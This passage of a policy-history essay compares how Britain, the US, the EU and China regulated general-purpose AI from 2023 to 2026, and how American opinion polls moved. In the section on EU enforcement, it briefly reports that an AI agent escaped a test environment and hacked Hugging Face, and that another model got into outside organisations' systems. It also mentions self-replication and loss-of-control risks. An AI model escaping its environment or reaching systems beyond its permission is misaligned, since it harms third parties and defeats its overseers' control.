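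| London: taskforce, then AI Safety Institute, April to November | New body | Any year in which ministers found the money | The same as in Washington |
| London: Bletchley summit, November | Existing power reused | Always; a House of Lords committee raised the idea in 2018 | Governments willing to attend |
| Brussels: duties on general-purpose models, December | Existing draft amended | April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act | A credible compute threshold for the strictest duties, about 2020 |
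| Brussels: an office to supervise those models, December | New body | 2017, when MEPs asked for an agency | Rules for it to enforce |

The third column is strong evidence against the explanation that governments lacked policy levers. None of the American or British measures needed a new law, and the EU already had a draft law to amend. In 2016, when the White House wanted to hear about milestones toward general AI, an existing statute would have let it demand the information.

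In 2016 a compute threshold would have been a guess, because nobody had shown that more computation reliably produced more capable models. OpenAI researchers published good evidence for that in January 2020, and GPT-3 supported it a few months later. Tests for dangerous capabilities are newer, and testers were still working out how to check for self-replication when they examined GPT-4. Officials also could not have tested a model without a company willing to give them access. The lack of policy instruments therefore explains government inaction before about 2020 quite well. An official who worried about catastrophe in 2016 could have paid for research and watched for milestones, but could not have written anything like the order's reporting rule.

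A lack of policy tools explains the next three years much less well. The American government knew by October 2022 that it could regulate AI through computing power, and the British white paper outlined a reporting rule in March 2023. Missing tools also did not stop governments once they wanted to act. Biden's order made companies report test results before NIST had written guidance on how to test, and it told the Energy Department to build tools it did not yet have for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. The administration could have ordered such tools in 2021, and they might have been ready by the time ChatGPT came out.

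### What moved the president

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), published by the Associated Press on the day of the signing, gives the fullest account. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled the president telling him "We can't move at a normal government pace". Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on AI, said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from three seconds of recording. He and Reed also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David.

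Journalists enjoyed the film story, but its importance is easy to overstate. Reed said only that if Biden had not already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. When it opened, nine days before the White House announced the companies' commitments, the talks with the companies were already well advanced.

Biden's interest went back at least to March. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, told WIRED that she had shown him ChatGPT just after he gave Bruce Springsteen a medal. According to Quartz, they asked it to explain a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware to a six- or seven-year-old, then to write a Supreme Court brief. This was weeks before the company heads visited the White House or Hinton left Google. Biden seems to have been struck by the technology itself rather than, like Sunak, by what its makers told him.

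This is the strongest support for the evidence explanation from any head of government, but it concerns forgery rather than catastrophic risk. By Boak and O'Brien's account, the forgeries Biden saw led him to give priority to labelling AI-generated content and protecting old people from voice scams. The order has a long passage on labelling. Nothing in his aides' stories explains the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or its mention of self-replicating software. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House, which helps explain the order's breadth but not its thresholds.

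Those parts more likely came from his staff. Buchanan had written about computing power before he joined the government, and he was not the only one with such a background. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a critical 2026 article in the Washington Examiner, notes that Buchanan and Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Georgetown centre, both entered the administration around early 2021. The centre's money came almost entirely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded work on catastrophic AI risk. The advocacy explanation does not easily account for the timing, since these people were in government two years before the turn. In that time they secured chip controls from the White House but no duties on American developers. They may well have supplied the content once the president had supplied the urgency, though shared funding does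 not prove who wrote which clause.

Reed and Zients are better witnesses than the anonymous sources on Sunak's meeting because they spoke on the record and close to the events. But they worked for a president about to seek re-election at 81, so they had a reason to present him as curious and energetic. Reed later took a job leading AI work at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that described him as Biden's "AI Whisperer" when it hired him (Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*). Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office, told Shivaram (2024) that the administration was under pressure and moved fast after ChatGPT, but she had left in February 2023 and was describing later events from outside.

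Aides told Landers and Barr (*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, 2023) that the former president had worked on the text. If the aides are right, Obama helped reverse the advice his own officials gave in 2016, that fears about general AI should hardly affect policy. The order relied on a statute that had been available to him throughout his presidency.

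## The European Union and China compared with Britain and the United States

President Biden had to stretch the Defense Production Act of 1950 to reach AI developers. European negotiators already had a draft AI law when ChatGPT came out, and China's internet regulator had approved rules on AI-generated media five days earlier. Officials in all four capitals then saw the same products and heard the same warnings at about the same time, so their different responses probably had domestic causes.

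### A law about uses

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It proposed strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants, but not for spam filters. The draft had no rules for models with many uses, such as language models. These fit the scheme badly because one customer may use a model to rank applicants and another to filter spam, and the developer may not know how each customer uses it.

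France tried to fill the gap in 2022, when it chaired the Council, where member governments negotiate EU laws. On 17 May, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, national officials discussed a French text on "general-purpose" systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Its examples included image and speech recognition, so the drafters were probably not thinking of chatbots, let alone catastrophe. Business lobbyists still objected that broad regulation of these systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", in the words of a statement on the Bulgarian Industrial Association's website.

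EU governments agreed their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out and too soon for it to have made any difference. *Council of EU* (2022), a press release, explains that some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that somebody might build into a high-risk product. Instead of applying those requirements directly, the governments left the Commission to decide later how to adapt them, after a consultation and a study of the likely effects.

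MEPs went further in 2023. On 17 April, seven weeks before Sunak announced his summit, twelve of those working on the Act answered the pause letter with their own letter calling for a world summit on very powerful AI. On 11 May two committees voted 84 to 7 for a text with rules for what the European Parliament's *AI Act* called "foundation models like GPT". The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

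The main change was to place duties on the developer of the model itself, whether or not anyone had yet built a product with it. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023), developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, check their data for bias, and register the model in a public database. Developers of text or image generators would also have to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on.

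"Health" and "safety" are broad enough to cover an engineered pandemic, but a drafter who had one in mind would presumably have mentioned it. The committees finished their text ten days after Geoffrey Hinton's interview and nearly three weeks before the extinction statement, so they had heard some of the warnings but still described the danger in the terms the Act already used.

### France changes sides

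Talks between Parliament, Council and Commission went fairly smoothly until 9 November. At a technical meeting that day, several governments objected to any rules on foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). France, Germany and Italy led the opposition. They soon agreed a joint paper that instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. All three had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm, eight days before the meeting.

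France had proposed rules for general-purpose AI only 18 months earlier. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) links the reversal to Mistral, a Paris start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. Its co-founder Cédric O had been President Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs and was a founding member of his party. O warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, which also lobbied against the rules. The three governments' paper said self-regulation would let European companies make their mark in the "global race of AI".

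The French reversal is much clearer evidence than the British record, where Sunak's government preferred light regulation throughout. In May 2022 France had no leading developer of language models and proposed rules for such models. By November 2023 it had one, Mistral, and it opposed the rules even though public warnings had become far more serious. France was chairing the Council in May 2022 and had to broker a compromise, so the 2022 text may not have shown what the French government wanted. Even so, the timing suggests that Mistral influenced the French position.

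It is harder to say whether this supports the industry explanation or the rivalry explanation, because Mistral's lobbyists and Macron wanted the same thing. It also explains little about the earlier neglect, since French officials were not working on catastrophic AI risk in 2022 either, when Mistral did not yet exist for them to protect.

### The December deal

Spain, which by then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise on 28 November (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It split general-purpose models into two tiers. Every developer would have to document its model, respect copyright and mark AI-generated content. Developers of models "with systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against hackers and report serious incidents. Developers in both tiers could show compliance by following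 a code of practice, which gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they wanted. But the Commission would have to approve this code, unlike a company's own, and a new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise the developers.

Under the Spanish text, officials would presume that a model was in the upper tier if its developer had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train it, the same threshold as in the order Biden had issued four weeks earlier. A model with 10,000 business users in the EU would also qualify. Negotiators settled the matter on the night of 8 December. In the final law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, and the number of users is only one of the factors the Commission may weigh when it designates a model below that threshold.

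That tenfold cut mattered because GPT-4 probably fell between the two figures, while no European model was known to have reached even the lower one. The final threshold therefore looked likely to burden an American company immediately and Mistral only later. This may have made it easier for the French government to accept, though nobody seems to have said so.

According to the European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs also secured the stricter duties for the upper tier, which included evaluating and red-teaming models. The law's preamble defends the threshold only modestly, calling training computation "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do (recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*). The total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, and the Commission can change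 the threshold as technology improves.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* covers catastrophic risks. It lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken from the Bletchley Declaration. The recital introduces them as risks that "international approaches" have identified, so the EU's lawmakers were also quoting others. The same list includes bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", which is far short of extinction.

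A recital explains a law and does not bind anyone by itself, but this one gives regulators good grounds for interpreting the binding duty to reduce systemic risk as covering loss of control. Neither Britain nor the United States turned its warnings into legislation in 2023.

### China regulates what people see

China's regulators moved fastest, mainly because they had already issued two similar sets of rules. One, in force from March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, and the other covered "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated text, images, video and voices. Regulating chatbots in the same way did not require a new theory of what was dangerous about AI.

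The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies published the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* on 13 July 2023, effective 15 August. The final text was softer than the April draft. It encouraged innovation, and it required providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, whereas the draft had required content to be true. But it kept the political limits on content and the security assessment.

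The final rules also left out organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This is sensible for a content regulator, whose concern is what the public might read. But it means the rules do not cover the period before release, when the danger of a system escaping its makers may begin.

The Chinese government took more power over the release of AI products than any of the others. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after regulators cleared it. Neither the British nor the American AI Safety Institute could hold back a product. Chinese officials therefore had a strong policy instrument for general-purpose models in the summer of 2023, and they used it to control political speech, a choice that the levers explanation cannot account for.

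### The initiative and the summit

Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It called on developers to always keep AI under human control, and on governments to stop terrorists misusing it. It also opposed technological monopolies, coercive measures and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before. The initiative also called for talks under the United Nations on an international body to govern AI, with more say for developing countries.

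Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China at Bletchley. He told the opening session that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. China had just complained about exclusive groups, so it had good reason to accept an invitation to join one, and its attendance is only weak evidence that it feared AI. Attending also required little of China. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China had joined a commitment to test models before release, but this is probably a mistake, because the British organisers had deliberately left China out of the session on testing.

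### What Chinese scientists and officials said about control

Chinese scientists warned of catastrophe in much the same words as their Western colleagues. Some signed the extinction statement. In October 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only Turing Award winner, met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others at Ditchley Park near Oxford. They agreed on a statement that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. It urged governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, and developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

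Chinese officials discussed AI risks in vaguer terms. On 28 April 2023, three days before Hinton's interview, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to value the development of "general artificial intelligence" and to guard against its risks. On 30 May, by coincidence the day of the extinction statement, Xi's National Security Commission called for better governance of AI security. Neither body said what the risks were. The Chinese phrase for general AI can mean either a machine that matches people or a general-purpose product like ChatGPT.

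A national standards committee was much more explicit in September 2024, when it published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework named a future risk that AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. Diplomats had cut a milder version of that idea from the Bletchley Declaration. Whoever asked for the cut, Chinese officials were willing to publish a blunter version under their own name ten months later.

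But the framework was advisory, and China's binding rules still dealt with what the public could see, including new ones from September 2025 that required labels on AI-generated content. Chinese officials had got about as far on loss of control as British officials had in their 2021 strategy, which described the risk as serious but attached no duties to it.

### The four governments side by side

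| | Who led | Harms emphasised | Main instruments of 2023 | Binding? | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The prime minister and a small team | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control | A summit, a testing institute, access to models | No | A white paper that left AI to existing regulators |
| United States | The president and White House staff | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, fraud, discrimination | Company promises, an executive order, a testing institute | The reporting duty was, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Export controls on chips, a voluntary guide to AI risk |
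| European Union | MEPs and national governments | Harm to health, safety, rights and democracy; weapons and loss of control in the preamble | A law with two tiers of duties for general-purpose models | Yes, from August 2025 | The AI Act, in draft since April 2021 |
| China | The internet regulator | Subversive or false content, discrimination, breaches of privacy | Rules for public services, with a security assessment | Yes, from August 2023 | Rules on algorithms and AI-generated media |

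The European Union and China, which already had AI rules under way, made binding rules for general-purpose models and gave catastrophe the least space in them. Britain and the United States had no such law in progress, and their leaders talked about catastrophe the most. Four cases are too few to rule out chance, but a plausible explanation is that officials who already have a draft law or a set of duties tend to fit new events into it, as the Italian privacy authority did with ChatGPT. Sunak had no AI bill to defend, so he and his advisers were free to decide what the problem was.

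The comparison partly supports the ownership explanation, that governments ignored catastrophic risk because nobody was responsible for it. Rules did come sooner where somebody was already in charge of AI. But officials in Brussels and Beijing were responsible for product safety, rights and public order, and they kept working on those. Nobody in either place was responsible for catastrophic risk, which a supporter of the explanation could cite in its defence. Nobody in the White House was responsible for it either, though, and in London the push came from the prime minister, although the Office for AI had been formally responsible for it since 2021.

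ChatGPT and the warnings that followed explain why all four governments acted on general-purpose models within about a year, but not why they acted so differently. Chinese scientists signed the same statement as British ones, and Ursula von der Leyen quoted it to the European Parliament in September, but the rules that China and the EU had been drafting changed much less than Sunak's agenda did. Expert warnings seem to have had the most effect where they reached a leader who was free to act on them.

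Rivalry predicts how strict the rules would be better than the other explanations do. France turned against binding rules once it had a national champion, and Biden's threshold spared every existing American model. But the French, German and Italian governments lost the argument over binding duties in December, and all the member states endorsed the final text two months later. By then the Act had been in progress for nearly three years, and European elections were due in June 2024. Abandoning it over one chapter would have been embarrassing. Working through an existing bill had diluted the alarm about AI, but it also protected the rules that the alarm produced. Britain's testing agreements and Biden's order had no such protection.

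The four cases are not fully independent. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure in the Spanish compromise almost certainly came from Washington, and the phrase about loss of control came from Bletchley. Without the British summit, EU lawmakers might have had no agreed wording to borrow.

### Brussels starts to enforce

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists its powers to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and ask it to withdraw the model from the market. The AI Office says it would rather start with discussions with the companies, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

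A small staff may limit the EU AI Office's choices. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Meanwhile, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the new powers began. The rules about uses that the Commission started with in 2021 are therefore still postponed, while the rules about models, which it left out, are in force.

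Their first test came almost at once. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU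 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and both incidents happened during tests. But under recital 110, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

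The exemption makes sense in a law about products, because a toy that never leaves the factory cannot hurt a child, but it is much less suited to AI that can act by itself. Chinese regulators drew almost the same line in 2023. Biden's order, by contrast, required companies to report while a model was still in training, but it had been revoked 18 months before the incidents. The Commission may still persuade a court that its powers cover AI in the laboratory. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience calling current safeguards "entirely inadequate".

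### Beijing rejects a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and said this would need China's cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

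Chinese authorities published the third version of their safety framework on the same day. On 15 September Guo was more conciliatory, saying that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI getting out of control, but that no single country or company could find the answer alone and the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

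Rivalry explains well why Beijing accepted that AI could get out of control but rejected a remedy that might have preserved an American lead. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Chinese officials may also have doubted the sincerity of rivals who had been racing for years, as many Western critics did in 2023.

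Official Chinese warnings about AI also concern political control. That weekend the minister of state security published an essay that listed the threat to China's political regime among six main risks from AI, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. When Chinese officials promise to keep AI under control, they may mean control by humans, by the party or both. Their binding rules so far have mostly served the party.

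## Public opinion before and after the turn

Unlike China's leaders, Sunak, Biden and the European governments faced competitive elections. If public opinion explains the turn, voters in those countries should have started asking for action in 2023, before their governments acted.

The best polls for testing this are American, because a few US pollsters asked the same question before and after ChatGPT's release. They are only a partial test, since a British prime minister called the first summit.

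### Worry without urgency

In the spring of 2015 Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone, asking how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried. So 44 per cent reported roughly the fear that Boris Johnson mocked four years later, when he joked about terminators at the United Nations.

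Worry about AI seems to have had little to do with news about it. Only 12 per cent of respondents had heard a lot about recent progress, and they were about as worried as people who had heard nothing. Education mattered much more. Among people who had not gone beyond high school, 54 per cent were worried, against 28 per cent of college graduates. Ministers and their advisers are mostly graduates, so this worry was probably less common among their colleagues than among the public.

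The most detailed survey from before the turn is Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), based on an online questionnaire that 2,000 American adults answered in June 2018. They were asked to imagine machines that could do almost every economically useful task better than a typical person. About a third expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, including 12 per cent who chose the worst answer, which mentioned possible human extinction. The median respondent saw a 54 per cent chance of such machines by 2028. Ordinary Americans thus expected something like human-level AI much sooner than the White House had in 2016.

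Even so, people did not treat AI risk as pressing. Asked to rate global risks drawn from a list of 15, they put harm from AI among the least likely and least damaging over the next ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that most respondents may not have thought AI very dangerous, or may have expected advanced AI within a decade but its harms later.

Respondents also rated 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. Privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation ranked highest. A failure of a critical AI system that killed at least a tenth of humanity ranked near the bottom for likelihood. Respondents rated it slightly less important than AI that unintentionally goes against its users' values, for example by physically hurting someone. They presumably rated the larger disaster lower because they thought it improbable.

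Support for managing or regulating AI was already very broad. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that AI or robots need careful management, as had 88 per cent of people in the European Union in 2017. AI Impacts lists a 2022 poll by the research organisation MITRE and the pollster Harris in which 82 per cent wanted regulation. These figures are less impressive than they look, because hardly anyone favours careless management and respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

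The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable because Pew described AI at greater length in 2021. The December interviews took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the early publicity had evidently not alarmed many people.

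### Concern rises in 2023

Monmouth University (2023) repeated its question about AI's threat to human existence at the end of January and found 55 per cent of respondents worried, up from 44. The sample was 805 adults and the margin of error was 5.7 points, but the 11-point rise is too large to put down to chance.

Monmouth's two polls were almost eight years apart, so they cannot show how much of the rise in worry came after ChatGPT. In the later poll, 60 per cent of respondents had heard of products like ChatGPT, but people who followed AI news closely were no more worried than the rest. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good had barely changed, from 42 to 41 per cent. This fits Kingdon's view that symbols mainly reinforce concerns people already have. In the later poll, 55 per cent also favoured a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines, more than three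 months before Sam Altman asked senators for something similar.

In April YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. In a mid-May online poll of 4,415 adults by Reuters and Ipsos, 61 per cent saw AI as a potential threat to civilisation (*Poll*, 2023).

Differences in the questions explain the move from 55 to 46 to 61 per cent within four months better than a sharp fall and rise in fear does. It is easier to believe that a machine "could eventually pose a threat" than that it "will cause the end" of humanity, and a threat to civilisation may fall well short of extinction. Monmouth also polled by telephone, while Reuters and Ipsos polled online. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes AI as "a varied and shifting concept", so even Monmouth's identically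 worded questions are less comparable than they look, because someone who pictured a film robot in 2015 may have pictured a chatbot in 2023.

The highest figure came in July, when YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, and 70 per cent agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40 per cent agreed with the same sentence. Monmouth's 2015 poll found a gap in the same direction between graduates and everyone else.

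Pew's next survey, from 31 July to 6 August, is the best evidence that opinion moved, because Pew had asked the same question in December and now had 11,201 respondents. The share who were more concerned than excited had risen from 38 to 52 per cent. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld (2023) that this was "a notable shift in public opinion" for an eight-month period. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that the share mostly concerned also rose among those who had heard a lot about AI, from 31 to 47 per cent, so greater awareness alone does not explain the change. But the question was about daily life, and 53 per cent of respondents thought AI was doing more to hurt than help people's privacy. Pew's figures do not show how many were thinking of catastrophe.

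### Agreement is not salience

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. They may name more than one. In April 2023, according to Gallup (2023), 18 per cent named the government or poor leadership and 14 per cent the economy in general. About two people in a sample of 1,013 named the advance of computers or technology, a category that covers much more than AI. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, nobody did. Over the next six months the figure never rose above 1 per cent, according to Gallup (2024).

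Gallup's question sets a high bar, since an issue can matter a good deal without being the first that comes to mind. Asking people to rate a list of issues sets a lower one. In June 2023, ten days after Sunak announced his summit, The Economist/YouGov (2023) asked 1,500 Americans how important each of 15 issues was to them, from inflation to criminal justice reform, but AI was not on the list. The omission is better evidence of the pollsters' judgement than of voters' views, but political pollsters usually notice when a subject starts to matter in elections. Even when YouGov asked about possible causes of human extinction in April, at least four others worried more Americans than AI did.

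| Date | Americans' answers | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–18 December 2022 | Pew Research Center: 38% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | |
| 26–30 January 2023 | Monmouth University: 55% worried about a threat to human existence | |
| 29 March | | British white paper proposes no new law for the time being |
| 3–25 April | Gallup: about 2 people in 1,013 name technology as a top problem | Britain announces its taskforce, 24 April |
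| 9–15 May | *Poll*: 61% see a potential threat to civilisation | |
| 7 June | | Sunak announces the summit |
| July | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*: 70% of voters agree with the extinction statement | White House announces companies' commitments, 21 July |
| 31 July–6 August | Pew Research Center: 52% more concerned than excited | |
| 1–21 November | Gallup: nobody names technology as a top problem | Bletchley summit, 1–2 November, just after Biden's order |

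### Who was writing about AI

Press coverage is distinct from both concern and salience, though it can affect them. *Setting the AI Agenda*, the Swedish study that sorted articles by type of risk, starts from a well-known idea in media research that the news influences which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. Earlier work in Sweden had found that the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time.

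The Swedish researchers searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, read these and judged that the main argument concerned short-term risk in 31 pieces and long-term risk in 11, while the other 32 made no central argument about risk.

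Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces. Politicians wrote about a dozen, none of them about long-term risk. *Setting the AI Agenda* concludes that an academic elite rather than a political one was leading the debate. But no computer scientist wrote any of the pieces on long-term risk, and a single mathematician wrote four of them.

The sample is small, and opinion pages contain only what editors accept. The study's definition of long-term risk as "hypothetical or existential" also includes a judgement that worried scientists would dispute. One author had co-written two of the pieces, though her colleagues classified those. Still, the result is a useful check on the opinion explanation. If Swedish politicians had felt pressure from voters over catastrophic AI risk, one might expect at least one of them to have written about it.

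Two other studies that the Swedish researchers review suggest that the press was not building pressure before the turn. One, on mostly American coverage of AI, found that mentions of risks such as surveillance and biased data fell in 2020 and 2021. The other found that coverage of chatbots and similar systems rose and fell with technical breakthroughs and policy debates. So some of the coverage that worried the public in 2023 was probably a response to what governments were already doing.

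### Acting ahead of the voters

Worry about AI was widespread years before governments acted, and it was growing when they did. But almost no voters treated it as a priority, so ministers had little electoral reason to put AI first, and voters cannot have forced the turn.

Leaders may still have acted to avoid being blamed by voters later, as politicians often do. Biden's regret about social media and Sunak's remarks about people's fears both fit this motive. It is hard to rule out, because when a leader prevents an outcry, there is no outcry to cite as evidence.

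The content of the measures counts against the idea that governments were anticipating voters' concerns, at least in London. Americans in 2018 were most concerned about privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and manipulation, and Pew found that privacy was a leading worry in 2023. A prime minister seeking future votes would probably have started with those issues and jobs, rather than with pathogens and the loss of human control. Biden's order did cover labelling and fraud, so anticipation of voters' concerns explains more of what happened in Washington.

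Influence also ran from leaders to the public. Pew's August poll came after the extinction statement, the summit announcement and the White House commitments, any of which may have alarmed people. *Setting the AI Agenda* cites research finding that Swedish voters tended to follow the parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. But official alarm cannot explain Monmouth's January result, because no government had yet said anything new about extinction.

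Voters' indifference helps explain the earlier neglect, but only in the sense that it allowed it. A government could read that 44 per cent of its citizens feared for the human race, do nothing, and lose no votes. Voters were still indifferent when Sunak and Biden acted, so their indifference was evidently not enough to prevent action. Governments also had other reasons to set public opinion aside. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters thought large-scale risks from AI were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. Before 2023, officials who had to choose between the two groups went with the experts.

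### The polls of 2025 and 2026

Americans' concern about AI has barely moved since the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center found 51 per cent more concerned than excited in August 2024, 50 per cent in June 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026. Over the same period Biden signed an order on AI, Trump revoked it, and Washington turned to voluntary reviews of new models. Steady concern cannot explain these two changes of direction. Worry about work did grow, and the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026.

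Very large majorities still favour action. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 per cent of American voters call it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because the question combines two subjects, a voter who cares only about jobs would say yes, so the figure does not show support for rules about catastrophe.

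The salience of AI has started to rise from a very low base. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues by importance to voters, but it had gained more in importance than any other issue over the previous year. On Gallup's (2026) open question, 1 per cent of respondents named technology in April 2026, and less than half a per cent did in each of the other six months from January to July.

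In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, held between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of all those polled, did not put AI in their top two. Some of them may have meant extinction in a few centuries, or ticked a box without much thought. Others may think they cannot do anything about it by voting.

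Jain argues that the danger of AI stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Thalidomide similarly shifted opinion in favor of Kefauver's drug bill.

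Policy has only loosely followed majority opinion. The US law closest to what majorities wanted is California's SB 53 of 2025. A stricter bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024, when just over half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Congress has had little electoral reason to go further. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April 2026 which issues would matter most to voters in that November's elections. Ninety-three per cent included inflation and the cost of living in their top three, and 6 per cent included AI or data centres.

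## The retreat of 2024 and 2025 and the renewed concern of 2026

American voters were about as concerned about AI in the summer of 2025 as in the summer of 2023. Over the same two years, their federal government dropped most of its talk of catastrophic risk, and the international summits that Sunak had started turned to investment and access. Then, in September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies asked for a slower pace, 20 governments called for control of frontier models, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. The suspected causes of the 2023 turn did not all weaken or return together, so these reversals help show which of them mattered.

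### From Seoul to Paris

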